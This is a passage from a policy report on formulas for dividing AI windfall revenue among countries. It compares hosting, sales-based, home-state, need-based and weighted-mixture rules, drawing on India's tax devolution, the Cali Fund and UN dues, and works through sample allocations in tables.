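The old state formula increased a company's tax if it had property in the state, and states removed that penalty to attract investment. Dividing a common pot by computing capacity would instead increase the income of governments that hosted more of it, so they would bid for it. If the pot were $500 billion a year and worldwide capacity were 50 gigawatts, a state with no capacity that added one gigawatt would receive 1/51 of the pot, or $9.8 billion a year. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs very roughly $50 billion, including chips, so the payments would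 cover the whole cost in about five years, even if nobody used the machines. A state that already had 67% of the capacity would gain only about $3.2 billion a year from adding the same gigawatt, because most of any increase would come out of its own share.

Companies could collect much of this money by asking states to compete for their computers. A state would still gain if it paid a company $9 billion a year to build there. The pot is meant to move money from AI developers to governments, but a hosting rule would encourage governments to give it back.

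### A fee instead of a share

The same incentive would undermine an agreement to limit computing. MAGIC and Forethought's draft treaty both restrict training outside the project, so they rely on governments to report large data centres and sometimes stop them. A formula that paid several billion dollars for each gigawatt would give those governments a strong reason to approve more capacity. A state would also need spare capacity if it later broke the agreement.

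A hosting fee with a cap would remove most of this incentive. Let f be a yearly payment per unit of capacity, and let Qᵢ be the amount that the treaty allows state i to host. The state receives

Hᵢ = f × (the smaller of Cᵢ and Qᵢ)

and nothing for capacity above the limit. At $100 million per gigawatt, 50 gigawatts would cost $5 billion a year, or 1% of a $500 billion pot. The other 99% would be divided by a different rule. The fee would stay the same when AI profits rose, which suits a payment for grid upgrades and water.

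States would still fight over the limits. If the treaty based them on capacity at a future date, governments would hurry to build before then. Using capacity in a past year would avoid the rush but pay the countries that happened to build first. An international developer could solve this more easily because it decides where to build. It could invite states to bid and choose those asking for the lowest fee, as long as the sites were secure and no country held more than a set amount of the capacity. Some states might ask for no fee. The developer should also require that part of any fee go to the district around the site, because the burdens on that district are the reason for paying a fee.

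### Customers and Amount A

Customers are harder to move than data centres. A formula can therefore count sales:

Aᵢ = P × Sᵢ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

where Sᵢ is what customers in state i spend on the AI systems that fund the pot. Companies and governments could do little to change their shares except by selling or buying more AI, which a treaty is less likely to discourage than building data centres. There is also an argument from fairness. Customers pay for a developer's rent through higher prices, and this rule sends some of it back to their countries.

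Dividing revenues by sales would favor countries with more purchasing power. A lawyer in Geneva who pays $200 a month would add ten times as much to Switzerland's share as a student in Nairobi who pays $20 would add to Kenya's, and someone without an internet connection would add nothing. The resulting shares would probably be fairly similar to shares by economic size.

The most developed version is Amount A, part of a tax agreement that about 140 countries negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit above 10% of revenue, though it exempts mining and oil extraction and regulated financial services. A quarter of the profit above the 10% line would become taxable in the countries where the customers are. If R is the company's revenue, Rᵢ its revenue from customers in state i and π its profit,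 the profit that state i may tax is

0.25 × (π − 0.10R) × Rᵢ / R

with some reductions for profit that the state already taxes.

The developer in the earlier example has revenue of $600 billion and a profit of $250 billion. Amount A would not reallocate the first $60 billion of profit. It would reallocate a quarter of the remaining $190 billion, or $47.5 billion, and a country with 2% of the sales could tax $950 million of that. At a tax rate of 25%, that country would collect about $238 million, and all countries together would collect $11.9 billion, just under 5% of the profit. The Windfall Clause would raise only $1.3 billion from the same company. The comparison slightly favors Amount A, because the developer's home country would collect part of the $11.9 billion on sales to its own residents.

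The 10% line only roughly approximates a normal return, because it is based on revenue and investors care about the return on the money they put in. The developer's investors needed a $100 billion return on their $1 trillion, so a line at $60 billion counts $40 billion of their normal return as excess profit. Because AI needs an unusual amount of capital for each dollar of sales, an AI version of Amount A should probably use a percentage of investment instead. The existing version would also not cover companies that are growing fast without making a profit, however many countries they sell to.

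A customer's location can be hard to determine. A developer may sell model access to a software company in Dublin that serves users in Kenya. Amount A uses the location of the final customer or user, and allows companies to estimate it from economic statistics when they cannot trace it. Without such a rule, a company could sell everything through a reseller in a small country and give that country a very large share.

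The OECD estimated that Amount A would move taxing rights over about $200 billion of profit a year and raise tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion, based on 2021 data. In 2023 the OECD published the text of a convention to implement Amount A, but governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and it remained unsigned in 2026. To take effect, the convention needs ratification by at least 30 countries holding at least 600 of 999 points, which it assigns mainly according to where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points, so the convention cannot take effect without it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States. A year later, governments agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules of the deal's other half, a global minimum tax.

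Some countries unilaterally tax large digital companies' local sales. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Amount A is better suited to dividing AI profits than a hosting rule, but it has so far failed because the country with the most to lose could block it.

### When the home state keeps everything

In the most extreme case, the state where the company is based scores one and every other state scores zero, so data centres and customers abroad do not affect the shares. Several American proposals from 2026 would divide AI wealth this way, although none would capture all of it.

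The most ambitious proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. His bill covers those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations so that the public's stake would be in AI, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions that hurt Americans.

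A 5% payout on a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion a year. Half of Anthropic's shares were worth about $550 billion at the offer price, and 5% of that is $27.5 billion. The company could not pay such a dividend out of profit while it was losing money, so the fund would have to sell shares or rely on companies that were already profitable. A tax of half the stock would also halve the stakes of foreign shareholders, including any governments that had followed Bostrom's model and bought shares.

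Critics of the bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. Companies could not easily escape a one-time tax once it passed, but founders who expected another might start their next company elsewhere. The danger is probably remote, because the bill has "virtually no chance" of passing Congress, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

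The companies have offered much less. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign wealth fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If these were the companies in Sanders's bill, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and a 5% payout would give each American roughly $100 a year. OpenAI's earlier *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI did not propose a way to finance it. The Decoder notes that the document is mostly about the United States, although it adds that solutions "must ultimately be global".

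The Trump administration has also acquired stakes in 41 companies and was considering one in the chip designer Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put stakes in AI companies into savings accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Both plans would keep the money in the United States.

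Public ownership may harm other countries in ways beyond the lost revenue. Prospect argues that a government holding hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want the companies to succeed and would be reluctant to regulate them. It suggests that giving up 5% could be a good deal for Altman if it protected him from regulation. His motive is a guess, but the conflict of interest is real, and a treaty limiting AI development would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Sanders's commission would have the power to slow the companies down, but using it might reduce the payment to every voter.

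Anthropic's offer differs because it does not name a country. In October 2026 the company said it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $55 billion at the later offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying it might explore donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations". The fund would belong to Anthropic, so no state would have a claim on it, and the company could choose recipients anywhere. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide about 34 cents for each person in the world.

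A home state could also need the money itself. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, as Prospect points out, and replacing even a small part of that would be expensive. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for a transfer worth 11% of American output. If the public captures about 15% of the income from AI, AI must make automated tasks five to seven times as productive as they are today. If the public captures 33%, the requirement falls to about 3.2 times. Sending half of that 33% to other countries would raise the requirement to about five times, cancelling most of the benefit of capturing more. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast, and it assumes that AI creates no new jobs, so it may exaggerate how much support Americans would need. Even so, a government that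 expects mass unemployment at home will find it hard to send the money abroad.

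## Weighted mixtures and the data they rely on

Dividing revenues according to population favours India, dividing them according to need favours the poorest countries, and dividing them according to investment or computing capacity favours the United States. A government that does badly under one indicator has little reason to accept a formula based on it alone. Supporters of mixtures conclude that no single indicator can win agreement, so a formula should combine several.

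Supporters of weighted mixtures also argue that they are fairer, because equal claims, need, investment and the burdens of hosting all seem to deserve some weight, and nobody has shown that one of them outranks the rest. Critics can object that only bargaining sets the weights. This is largely true, but governments would also bargain over a single-indicator formula, which gives one claim a weight of 100% and the others zero.

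### Adding and multiplying

The simplest mixture adds weighted shares:

sᵢ = w₁c₁ᵢ + w₂c₂ᵢ + … + wₘcₘᵢ

Here c₁ᵢ is the share that state i would receive if the first indicator were the only one used, and the weights w add up to one. Each weight is the fraction of the revenue divided according to its indicator. If population has a weight of 20%, a state with 5% of the people gets 5% of that 20%, or 1% of the total revenue.

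A formula can instead multiply the indicators. Each state then has the score

c₁ᵢ^w₁ × c₂ᵢ^w₂ × … × cₘᵢ^wₘ

and its share is its score divided by the sum of all states' scores. The table applies both methods to three states, giving population and computing capacity a weight of one half each.

| State | Share of population | Share of computing capacity | Share of the pot if added | Share of the pot if multiplied |
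|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 80% | 45% | 50% |

State A has half the people but no AI data centres. It gets a quarter of the money if the formula adds the two factors and nothing if it multiplies them. If State A then builds 0.1% of total capacity, its share rises by 0.05 percentage points under addition, but from zero to about 3.8% under multiplication. Multiplication would therefore give states with almost no capacity a strong reason to build small data centres just to raise their share, or to argue about what counts as a data centre.

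Multiplying indicators makes sense when they describe parts of the same claim. A country's need depends on both its population and how poor its people are, so the need rule multiplies population by an income weight, as does the Seabed Authority's geometric-mean formula. Addition suits population and computing capacity better because they support separate claims, and a state should not lose one claim because it lacks the other. The IMF's quota formula also adds its indicators before applying an exponent.

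### India's formula for sharing taxes

India has used additive mixtures for decades to divide tax revenue among its states. About every five years, the government appoints a Finance Commission to recommend how much of the central government's tax revenue the states should receive and how to divide it. Under the latest recommendations, in the Sixteenth Finance Commission's *Report for 2026-31*, 28 states together get 41% of the taxes that the central government has to share, or around ₹15 trillion (roughly $170 billion) in the first year.

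The table compares the new weights with the previous ones, using PRS's *Report Summary* for the comparison.

| Indicator | Weight, 2021–26 | Weight, 2026–31 | What raises a state's share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income distance | 45% | 42.5% | output per person far below the richest large states |
| Population | 15% | 17.5% | more people in the 2011 census |
| Demographic performance | 12.5% | 10% | slow population growth from 1971 to 2011 |
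| Area | 15% | 10% | a larger territory |
| Forest | 10% | 10% | more forest, or recent growth in it |
| Contribution to GDP | none | 10% | a larger economy |
| Tax effort | 2.5% | none | (dropped) |

Income distance is India's version of a need rule. The Commission averages output per person in Telangana, Karnataka and Haryana, subtracts each state's figure, and multiplies the gap by the state's population. This would give the richest states nothing or almost nothing, so the Commission assigns them the same gap as Tamil Nadu, the fourth-richest large state.

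Earlier commissions also tried dividing part of the money in proportion to population divided by income per person, which is the need rule with η at 1. The Tenth Finance Commission dropped this method because it placed too much of the burden on middle-income states. Suppose three equally populous states have incomes of $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 per person. The need rule gives them 57%, 29% and 14% of the money. Allocating it in proportion to each state's distance below a benchmark of $5,000 gives them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so the middle state does better. Negotiators who needed middle-income countries to support an AI agreement might prefer India's distance method for the same reason.

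Contribution to GDP is a new criterion. The Sixteenth Finance Commission wanted to recognise states that add to national growth, but shares directly proportional to output would have created very large differences between states, so it used the square root of output to narrow the gaps.

### Gains, losses and the dispute between states

Fourteen states gained and fourteen lost, although only about 2.4% of the money moved. The table shows some of the larger changes and the Commission's grouping of states by output per person.

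| State | Output per person | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | high | 3.65% | 4.13% |
| Kerala | high | 1.93% | 2.38% |
| Gujarat | high | 3.48% | 3.76% |
| Haryana | high | 1.09% | 1.36% |
| Madhya Pradesh | middle | 7.85% | 7.35% |
| Arunachal Pradesh | middle | 1.76% | 1.35% |
| West Bengal | middle | 7.52% | 7.22% |
| Uttar Pradesh | low | 17.94% | 17.62% |

The richer states had asked for much more. Telangana wanted a 50% weight for contribution to GDP, and Haryana wanted to cut the weight on income distance to 15% and raise that on tax effort to 35%. Manipur, one of the poorer states, asked for 55% on income distance, and several hilly states with large forests wanted 20% for forest. Most states asked for more weight on the criteria where they scored high.

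Poorer states can argue that they raise less tax per person even when they tax just as hard, so an extra rupee for health care does more good in their states. Richer states reply that they generate much of the revenue and that generous compensation gives poor states less reason to collect taxes or spend carefully. The Sixteenth Finance Commission accepts both arguments. *Implications Of The 16th Finance Commission Report On The Centre-State Fiscal Relationship* (Ranade, 2026) describes the result as a shift from pure equalisation towards rewarding performance. *India's 16th Finance Commission* (Chakraborty, 2026) notes the debate over its effect on poorer states.

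EY's *GoI-State Fiscal Transfers* reports that the GDP indicator reduces the shares of large poorer states and several northeastern and hilly ones. Two of the poorer states, Assam and Jharkhand, still gained slightly. The indicator does not explain every change, because the Commission also cut the weight on area, which hurts sparsely populated states such as Arunachal Pradesh. The Commission also found that updated data would have moved the shares significantly even under the old formula.

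The new GDP indicator is a weak incentive to grow and looks more like a concession to richer states. Suppose a state has half the benchmark income and receives 4% of both the GDP slice and the income-distance slice. If its output per person grows by 10% while other states don't grow, its share of all the money rises by about 0.02 percentage points through the GDP slice but falls by about 0.16 through the income-distance slice.

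The mixture already favoured poorer states only modestly. Uttar Pradesh will receive about 4% more per person than the average state, and about 42% more than Telangana, whose output per person is over three times as high. A need rule with η at 1 would give Uttar Pradesh more than three times as much per person as Telangana. Combining indicators weakens the effect of each, which makes agreement easier but can leave little of the original purpose.

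Some states complained even though their shares rose. Karnataka's chief minister, Siddaramaiah, said the state could lose ₹100 billion to ₹150 billion a year, according to Outlook Business' *16th Finance Commission Redraws Tax Devolution Map* (2026). He compared its new share with the 4.71% it received under the Fourteenth Finance Commission, rather than the 3.65% it received most recently. States sharing AI revenue would probably also judge each new formula against their best past share.

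### The Cali Fund for genetic data

International negotiators are trying to agree on a mixture for the Cali Fund, which depends on company payments, as a windfall fund for AI would. Countries created the fund under the UN's biodiversity convention in 2024. They asked companies that profit from genetic sequences in public databases, such as developers of medicines, cosmetics and new crop varieties, to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover.

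A group of experts drafted an additive formula, which a document from the convention, CBD (2026), records:

B + w₁CA + w₂CB + w₃CC + w₄CD

B is an equal payment to every recipient country. These payments take half of the money available to countries, and the other half is divided according to four weighted criteria. IISD reported that the fund is also meant to spend half its resources on needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves.

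The equal payments would protect small countries and those that score badly on the four criteria. But like any equal division among states, they would greatly favour people in tiny countries. If $1 billion were divided among 140 countries, the equal half would give about $357 per person in Tuvalu and a quarter of a cent per person in India.

At the convention's October 2026 summit in Yerevan, Armenia, governments confirmed the recommended payment rates but did not finish the other rules, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. They left several questions for the next summit in 2028, including how to distribute the money, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588, from five small companies. One estimate, which allows for uneven participation, is that it could raise $929 million a year.

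The shortfall is probably mainly because payment is voluntary, so a company that pays is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. The unfinished rules may matter too. A WWF-India director told The Straits Times, in *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, that companies want safeguards on how the fund will use their money. An AI fund that left its formula until later could give firms the same excuse not to pay.

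The data are also poor. Only 16% of the sequences in the main public databases are labelled with a country of origin, so a criterion based on origin would underpay countries whose genetic material is unlabelled. If the formula multiplied its criteria together, a country with no labelled sequences would get nothing. Dividing AI revenue by the origin of training data would be harder still, because much online text does not show where its author lived.

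### Floors and caps in the United Nations scale

The United Nations has long used floors, caps and adjustments for low income, though to divide costs rather than revenues. Squires and Lodge used its system of dues, the scale of assessments, to estimate η. The calculation for 2025 to 2027 starts from gross national income, averaged over three years and over six years, and deducts an amount for debt, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

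Countries with below-average income per person then get a discount. If Y is a country's national income, y its income per person and T the average for all members, the scale counts only

Y × [1 − 0.8 × (T − y) / T]

of its income. A country at half the average has 40% of its income disregarded, and one at a tenth of the average has 72% disregarded. Richer members make up the difference.

The UN General Assembly also set three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget ($35,000 on a budget of $3.5 billion), each of the least developed countries pays at most 0.01% ($350,000), and no member pays more than 22% ($770 million). The 22% limit benefits the United States, whose share of world output is larger.

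A fund that divides a gain could not copy this scale, because the discount for poor countries would reduce their payments. It could turn the discount into a bonus by giving each resident of a poorer country a weight of

1 + 0.8 × (T − y) / T

and each resident of a richer country a weight of 1. No weight could exceed 1.8, so a doubtful income figure would matter much less than under the need rule. With an average of $12,000, Somalia's reported income of $107 per person would give a Somali about 7% more than an Indian with $1,916. Under the need rule with η at 1, the Somali would get about 18 times as much. The disadvantage is that even the poorest country would receive less than twice as much per person as the richest.

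A floor on payments helps small states at the expense of the others. India's previous formula gave every state at least 2% of the money distributed by area. Twelve small states with 11.3% of the territory therefore received 24% of that money, which left less for the large states that the area indicator was supposed to help. The Sixteenth Finance Commission reduced the floor to 1.5%, because abolishing it at once would have hurt some small states too much.

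Caps have the opposite effect. If a fund used equal shares per person but allowed no state more than 10%, India and China would together lose about 15% of the fund. A cap may stop one state from dominating the fund, but this one would give India and China less per person than every other state.

### Disputed population counts

Nigeria's censuses show how population counts can become disputed when they decide both money and political power. The government threw out the results of the 1962 census after regions accused one another of inflating their numbers. Many Nigerians also distrusted the 1963 recount, and a military government cancelled the results of the 1973 census. In 2006 the official count put Kano, the largest northern state, at 9.4 million people and Lagos at 9.0 million. Lagos's government rejected this and claimed 17.5 million from its own count.

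The formula that divides federal revenue among Nigeria's states gives population a weight of 30%. On the official figures, Lagos received about 1.9% of the money for its population. If Nigeria had accepted Lagos's own count and left the other states' unchanged, this would have risen to about 3.5%. Lagos may have had a good case, but because the difference was so large, neither count could settle the argument.

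Governments have a stronger temptation to exaggerate their population under a need rule. If a government overstates its population by 10% without changing its total income, its people also look about 9% poorer. With η at 1, its score rises by 21%. A mixture reduces the reward for cheating, though sometimes by less than its weights suggest. Population has a direct weight of 17.5% in India's formula, but the formula also multiplies the income-distance and demographic components by population, so population affects how 70% of the money is divided.

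A fixed base year removes the reward for inflating later counts. India's commissions used the 1971 census for decades so that states with slow population growth would not lose money. Kerala's share of India's population, for example, fell from about 3.9% in 1971 to 2.8% in 2011. Faster-growing states bore the cost, because they had to provide schools and clinics for people the formula did not count.

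Moving to newer census figures was difficult after so long. The Fourteenth Finance Commission used both the 1971 and 2011 censuses. The Fifteenth based the population component on 2011 alone but added a reward for low fertility to compensate states that lost from the change. The Sixteenth thinks India should phase out that reward because it worries that the country will age before it becomes rich. But it kept a 10% weight for slow population growth between 1971 and 2011, since the alternatives it tried would have moved the shares too much. No state can change its past population growth, so this weight is compensation rather than an incentive.

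India has not completed a census since 2011, so the census data in its formula will be 20 years old when the formula expires in 2031. An AI agreement could initially set dates for updating its figures, before states know which of them an update would hurt.

### Income figures and exchange rates

Measured national income can rise without anyone becoming richer. In 2014 Nigeria updated its method of calculating GDP, which raised the figure for 2013 by 89%. The old method relied on the structure of the economy in 1990 and missed much of the growth in industries such as telecommunications and film. If the income figure in a need rule had risen by the same percentage, Nigeria's score would have fallen by 47% with η at 1. Under division by economic size, its score would have risen by 89%. Governments could therefore delay or speed up honest revisions, depending on the formula.

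Companies can distort GDP figures too. Ireland's reported GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved valuable assets such as patents there. AI companies could also move the rights to their models there, which would make ordinary Irish people look much richer than they are.

States have also disagreed about measuring poverty directly. Some Indian commissions used the number of people below the poverty line, but several states considered the estimates unreliable. Even poor states that might have benefited, including Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, opposed the indicator, and the Ninth Finance Commission dropped it.

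The choice of exchange rate also affects each state's share. India's income per person in 2023 was about $2,500 at market rates and about $10,000 after adjusting for its lower prices, compared with about $80,000 in the United States. With η at 1, a need rule would give an Indian 32 times as much as an American at market rates, but only eight times as much with the adjusted figures. India would therefore prefer market rates under a need rule, but adjusted figures under a contribution rule based on economic size, because they make its economy look larger.

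Income figures adjusted for local prices are better for comparing how well people live, so they suit a need rule. Market exchange rates suit a contribution rule better, since governments invest in AI and buy chips at world prices. But market rates can swing sharply. If a currency lost half its value, the country's income in dollars would halve and its need score would double, even if local prices had hardly changed. The United Nations normally uses market rates to set its dues but makes exceptions for severe distortions. It reports that in 2024 its Committee on Contributions chose price-adjusted exchange rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

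### What the protections cost

Averaging over several years reduces the effect of sudden swings. India's current formula averages output from 2018–19 to 2023–24 and leaves out 2020–21, the first year of the pandemic. But averaging also delays help for countries that suddenly become poorer. If a country's income per person halves after five steady years, its six-year average falls by only about 8%, so its need score rises by 9% instead of doubling.

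Governments can also argue over which years to average, because different periods favour different states after a recent boom or slump. The UN committee agreed that keeping one base period for as long as possible has advantages.

Outside auditors could recount the population in a sample of districts or compare reported output with satellite images of night-time lights. States would have to admit them and accept their findings, which many governments would see as an intrusion. Auditors can also come under pressure. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data for China and Saudi Arabia, among others. A fund could pay auditors from the shared revenue and give them long fixed terms, but it would still need a rule for cases where a powerful state refused them entry. The UN scale's market-rate income data would be easier to check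 than a census, although they also depend on national statistics offices.

Limiting how much a state's share can change makes payments more predictable and reduces the gain from a single false report. India's central government proposed limits on how far each state's share per person could rise or fall under each indicator. The Sixteenth Finance Commission instead chose its weights to keep changes gradual. Strict limits also slow the correction of mistakes. If a state's share could fall by no more than 5% a year, a state receiving twice what it should would need 14 years to reach the correct amount. Other states would be underpaid throughout, because the shares must add up to one.

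## One sum divided by each rule

Suppose the sum is $500 billion a year, close to the $488 billion that the firm in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would owe. The six groups below cover the world. The income groups come from the World Bank, which sorts countries by GNI per person every July.

### The six groups

| Group | Population (millions) | GDP ($ trillion) | Income per person | States | Share of AI computing capacity |
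|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 | 27.36 | $80,000 | 1 | 75% |
| China | 1,410 | 17.79 | $12,620 | 1 | 15% |
| India | 1,450 | 3.55 | $2,450 | 1 | 1% |
| Other high-income countries | 1,087 | 40.29 | $37,070 | 63 | 8% |
| Other middle-income countries | 3,164 | 15.44 | $4,880 | 102 | 1% |
| Low-income countries | 767 | 0.65 | $843 | 25 | 0% |
| World | 8,220 | 105.09 | $12,780 | 193 | 100% |

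The populations are for 2025. The world total comes from the World Bank, the low-income total from the World Bank's *Low income*, the American total from FRED's *Population, Total for United States* (2026), and the middle-income total from FRED's *Population, Total for Middle Income Countries* (2026). The populations of China and India are round figures, and those of the two "other" groups are found by subtraction.

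GDP figures are for 2023 and come from the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2023*, which covers all six groups in a single table. Using the later IMF projections in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026* would change the American, Chinese and Indian shares of world output by less than 0.4 percentage points each. Income per person is GDP divided by population, used here in place of GNI per person. The two usually differ by only a few percent for groups this large.

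The states are members of the United Nations. The World Bank's list has 218 economies (*Who moves up and why*, 2026) because it also includes territories such as Puerto Rico and Hong Kong.

The figures for computing capacity are the least certain. Epoch AI's estimate of cluster performance gives the United States about 75% and China 15%. This report splits the remaining 10% by assuming that nearly all of it is in rich countries. Each percentage point is worth $5 billion.

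### One calculation in full

Under the need rule with η = 1, a group's score is its population divided by its income per person. India's score is 1,450 million divided by 2,450, or about 591,800. The other scores are about 4,300 for the United States, 111,700 for China, 29,300 for other high-income countries, 648,400 for other middle-income countries and 909,800 for low-income countries. The six scores add up to about 2,295,400.

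India's share is therefore 591,800 / 2,295,400, or 25.8%. That is $128.9 billion, or $89 per person.

The mixture weights population, GDP and need equally. India has 17.6% of the world's people, 3.4% of its output and 25.8% of the need score. Its share is the average of the three, 15.6%, or $78.0 billion.

MacAskill's split needs more assumptions, because Forethought's draft treaty leaves 23% of the equity for later buyers. The assumptions here are that non-founding states buy all of that 23% in proportion to their GDP, that every state is in good standing, and that founders also share in the 10% reserved for states in good standing.

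### What each group would receive

The first table gives totals in billions of dollars a year.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Other high-income | Other middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 20.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 66.1 | 192.5 | 46.7 |
| Equal per state | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 163.2 | 264.2 | 64.8 |
| GDP | 130.2 | 84.7 | 16.9 | 191.7 | 73.5 | 3.1 |
| Need (η = 1) | 0.9 | 24.3 | 128.9 | 6.4 | 141.2 | 198.2 |
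| Computing capacity | 375.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| MacAskill's split | 261.2 | 39.2 | 11.5 | 128.2 | 53.1 | 6.8 |
| Mixture | 50.6 | 64.9 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 135.7 | 82.6 |

The second gives dollars per person.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Other high-income | Other middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Equal per state | 8 | 2 | 2 | 150 | 84 | 84 |
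| GDP | 381 | 60 | 12 | 176 | 23 | 4 |
| Need (η = 1) | 3 | 17 | 89 | 6 | 45 | 258 |
| Computing capacity | 1,096 | 53 | 3 | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| MacAskill's split | 764 | 28 | 8 | 118 | 17 | 9 |
| Mixture | 148 | 46 | 54 | 81 | 43 | 108 |

Replacing the need rule with computing capacity moves the most money between states, about $458 billion of the $500 billion, and $374 billion of that would go to the United States. Replacing equal shares per person with the mixture moves the least, about $88 billion.

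The United States and the low-income countries have nearly opposite interests. Computing capacity is the best rule for the United States and the worst for low-income countries, and the need rule is the reverse. Interests also differ among countries at similar income levels. The other high-income countries do best under GDP, which gives them almost five times as much as computing capacity does. Equal shares per state are the best rule for the other middle-income countries, which have 102 governments between them, but the worst for India, which receives only one share.

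China has much less at stake in the choice between equal shares per person and shares by GDP. Its income per person is close to the world average, so both rules give it almost the same amount. But it would lose a lot of that amount under the need rule, and nearly all of it under equal shares per state.

Under the mixture, Americans receive $148 each and people in low-income countries $108, but people in China, India and the other middle-income countries receive only about $43 to $54. The GDP part of the formula pays mostly rich countries and the need part pays mostly poor ones, so middle-income countries get little from either.

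MacAskill's row is hard to compare with the others because the United States would have to invest about $578 billion in a $1 trillion project. A normal return of 10% on that would be $58 billion, so roughly $203 billion of its $261 billion would be profit above a normal return, before any allowance for the risk of failure.

The result also depends on who buys the 23%. If American companies and residents bought all of it, the United States would receive about $376 billion, almost exactly what it gets under the computing capacity rule. India's payment would fall from $11.5 billion to $4.5 billion.

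The hosting rule would give a different result if it counted only the project's own data centres. The draft treaty puts half of them in the United States and half in the other founding countries, so the United States would receive $250 billion and the other founders would together receive the same amount. China, India and every low-income country would receive nothing.

### Compared with average income

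Equal shares of $61 per person would add 7.2% to average income in low-income countries, 2.5% in India and 0.5% in China, but less than 0.1% in the United States. Shares proportional to GDP would add just under 0.5% everywhere.

The need rule would add about 31% to average income in low-income countries and 3.6% in India. It would cost rich countries very little relative to their incomes. An American, for example, would get $58 a year less than under equal shares per person, or 0.07% of average income.

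Dividing the sum by computing capacity would add 1.4% to average income in the United States, more than any of the other six rules would. Even an extremely favourable formula would therefore not change American living standards much with a sum of this size. In low-income countries, where average income is $843, the need rule would provide $258 per person, compared with $4 under the GDP rule.

MacAskill's split adds about 1% to average income in both the United States and the low-income countries, or $764 per American and $9 per person in a low-income country.

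### Testing η and purchasing power

Adjusting GDP for local prices reverses the order of the two largest economies. In 2026, China's economy is projected to be $11.2 trillion smaller than America's at market exchange rates but $11.7 trillion larger after the adjustment, according to StatisticsTimes' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses IMF projections.

For a rough test, suppose the adjustment multiplies GDP by 4 in India, 3 in the other middle-income and low-income countries, 2 in China and 1.5 in the other high-income countries. These multipliers put China's output at about $35.6 trillion, near the $35 trillion that Our World in Data shows for 2024, and give the United States about 15% of the world total, which matches Bostrom's figure. The multipliers for the middle-income, low-income and high-income groups are assumptions. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

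| Rule | United States | China | India | Other high-income | Other middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | 130.2 | 84.7 | 16.9 | 191.7 | 73.5 | 3.1 |
| GDP, adjusted for prices | 73.6 | 95.7 | 38.2 | 162.6 | 124.6 | 5.2 |
| Need, η = 1, market rates | 0.9 | 24.3 | 128.9 | 6.4 | 141.2 | 198.2 |
| Need, η = 1, adjusted for prices | 2.9 | 37.4 | 99.0 | 13.1 | 144.6 | 203.0 |
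| Need, η = 2, market rates | 0.02 | 3.0 | 82.5 | 0.3 | 45.4 | 368.8 |

Raising η to 2 changes the division far more than the choice of exchange rate does. It moves about $171 billion, all of it to low-income countries, which would receive $481 per person, or 57% of their average income. India would lose $46 billion even though it is poor by world standards. The United States would get $18 million, about five cents per person.

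Adjusting for prices moves about $86 billion under the GDP rule but only $30 billion under the need rule. The need rule is less sensitive because its shares depend only on relative incomes, and the adjustment raises incomes in all the poorer groups. India still loses $30 billion under the need rule because its prices are especially low.

The need figures are also approximate because they treat each group as one country. Suppose half the people in the other middle-income group lived in countries with an average income of $2,000 and half in countries with an average of $7,760. The group's average would still be $4,880, but scoring the two halves separately would raise its payment from $141 billion to $188 billion. The low-income countries' payment would fall from $198 billion to $172 billion. A similar split among the low-income countries would have the opposite effect.

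A real fund would calculate each country's share separately, but the World Bank's 2023 table has no GDP figure for four of the 25 low-income countries (Eritrea, North Korea, South Sudan and Yemen).

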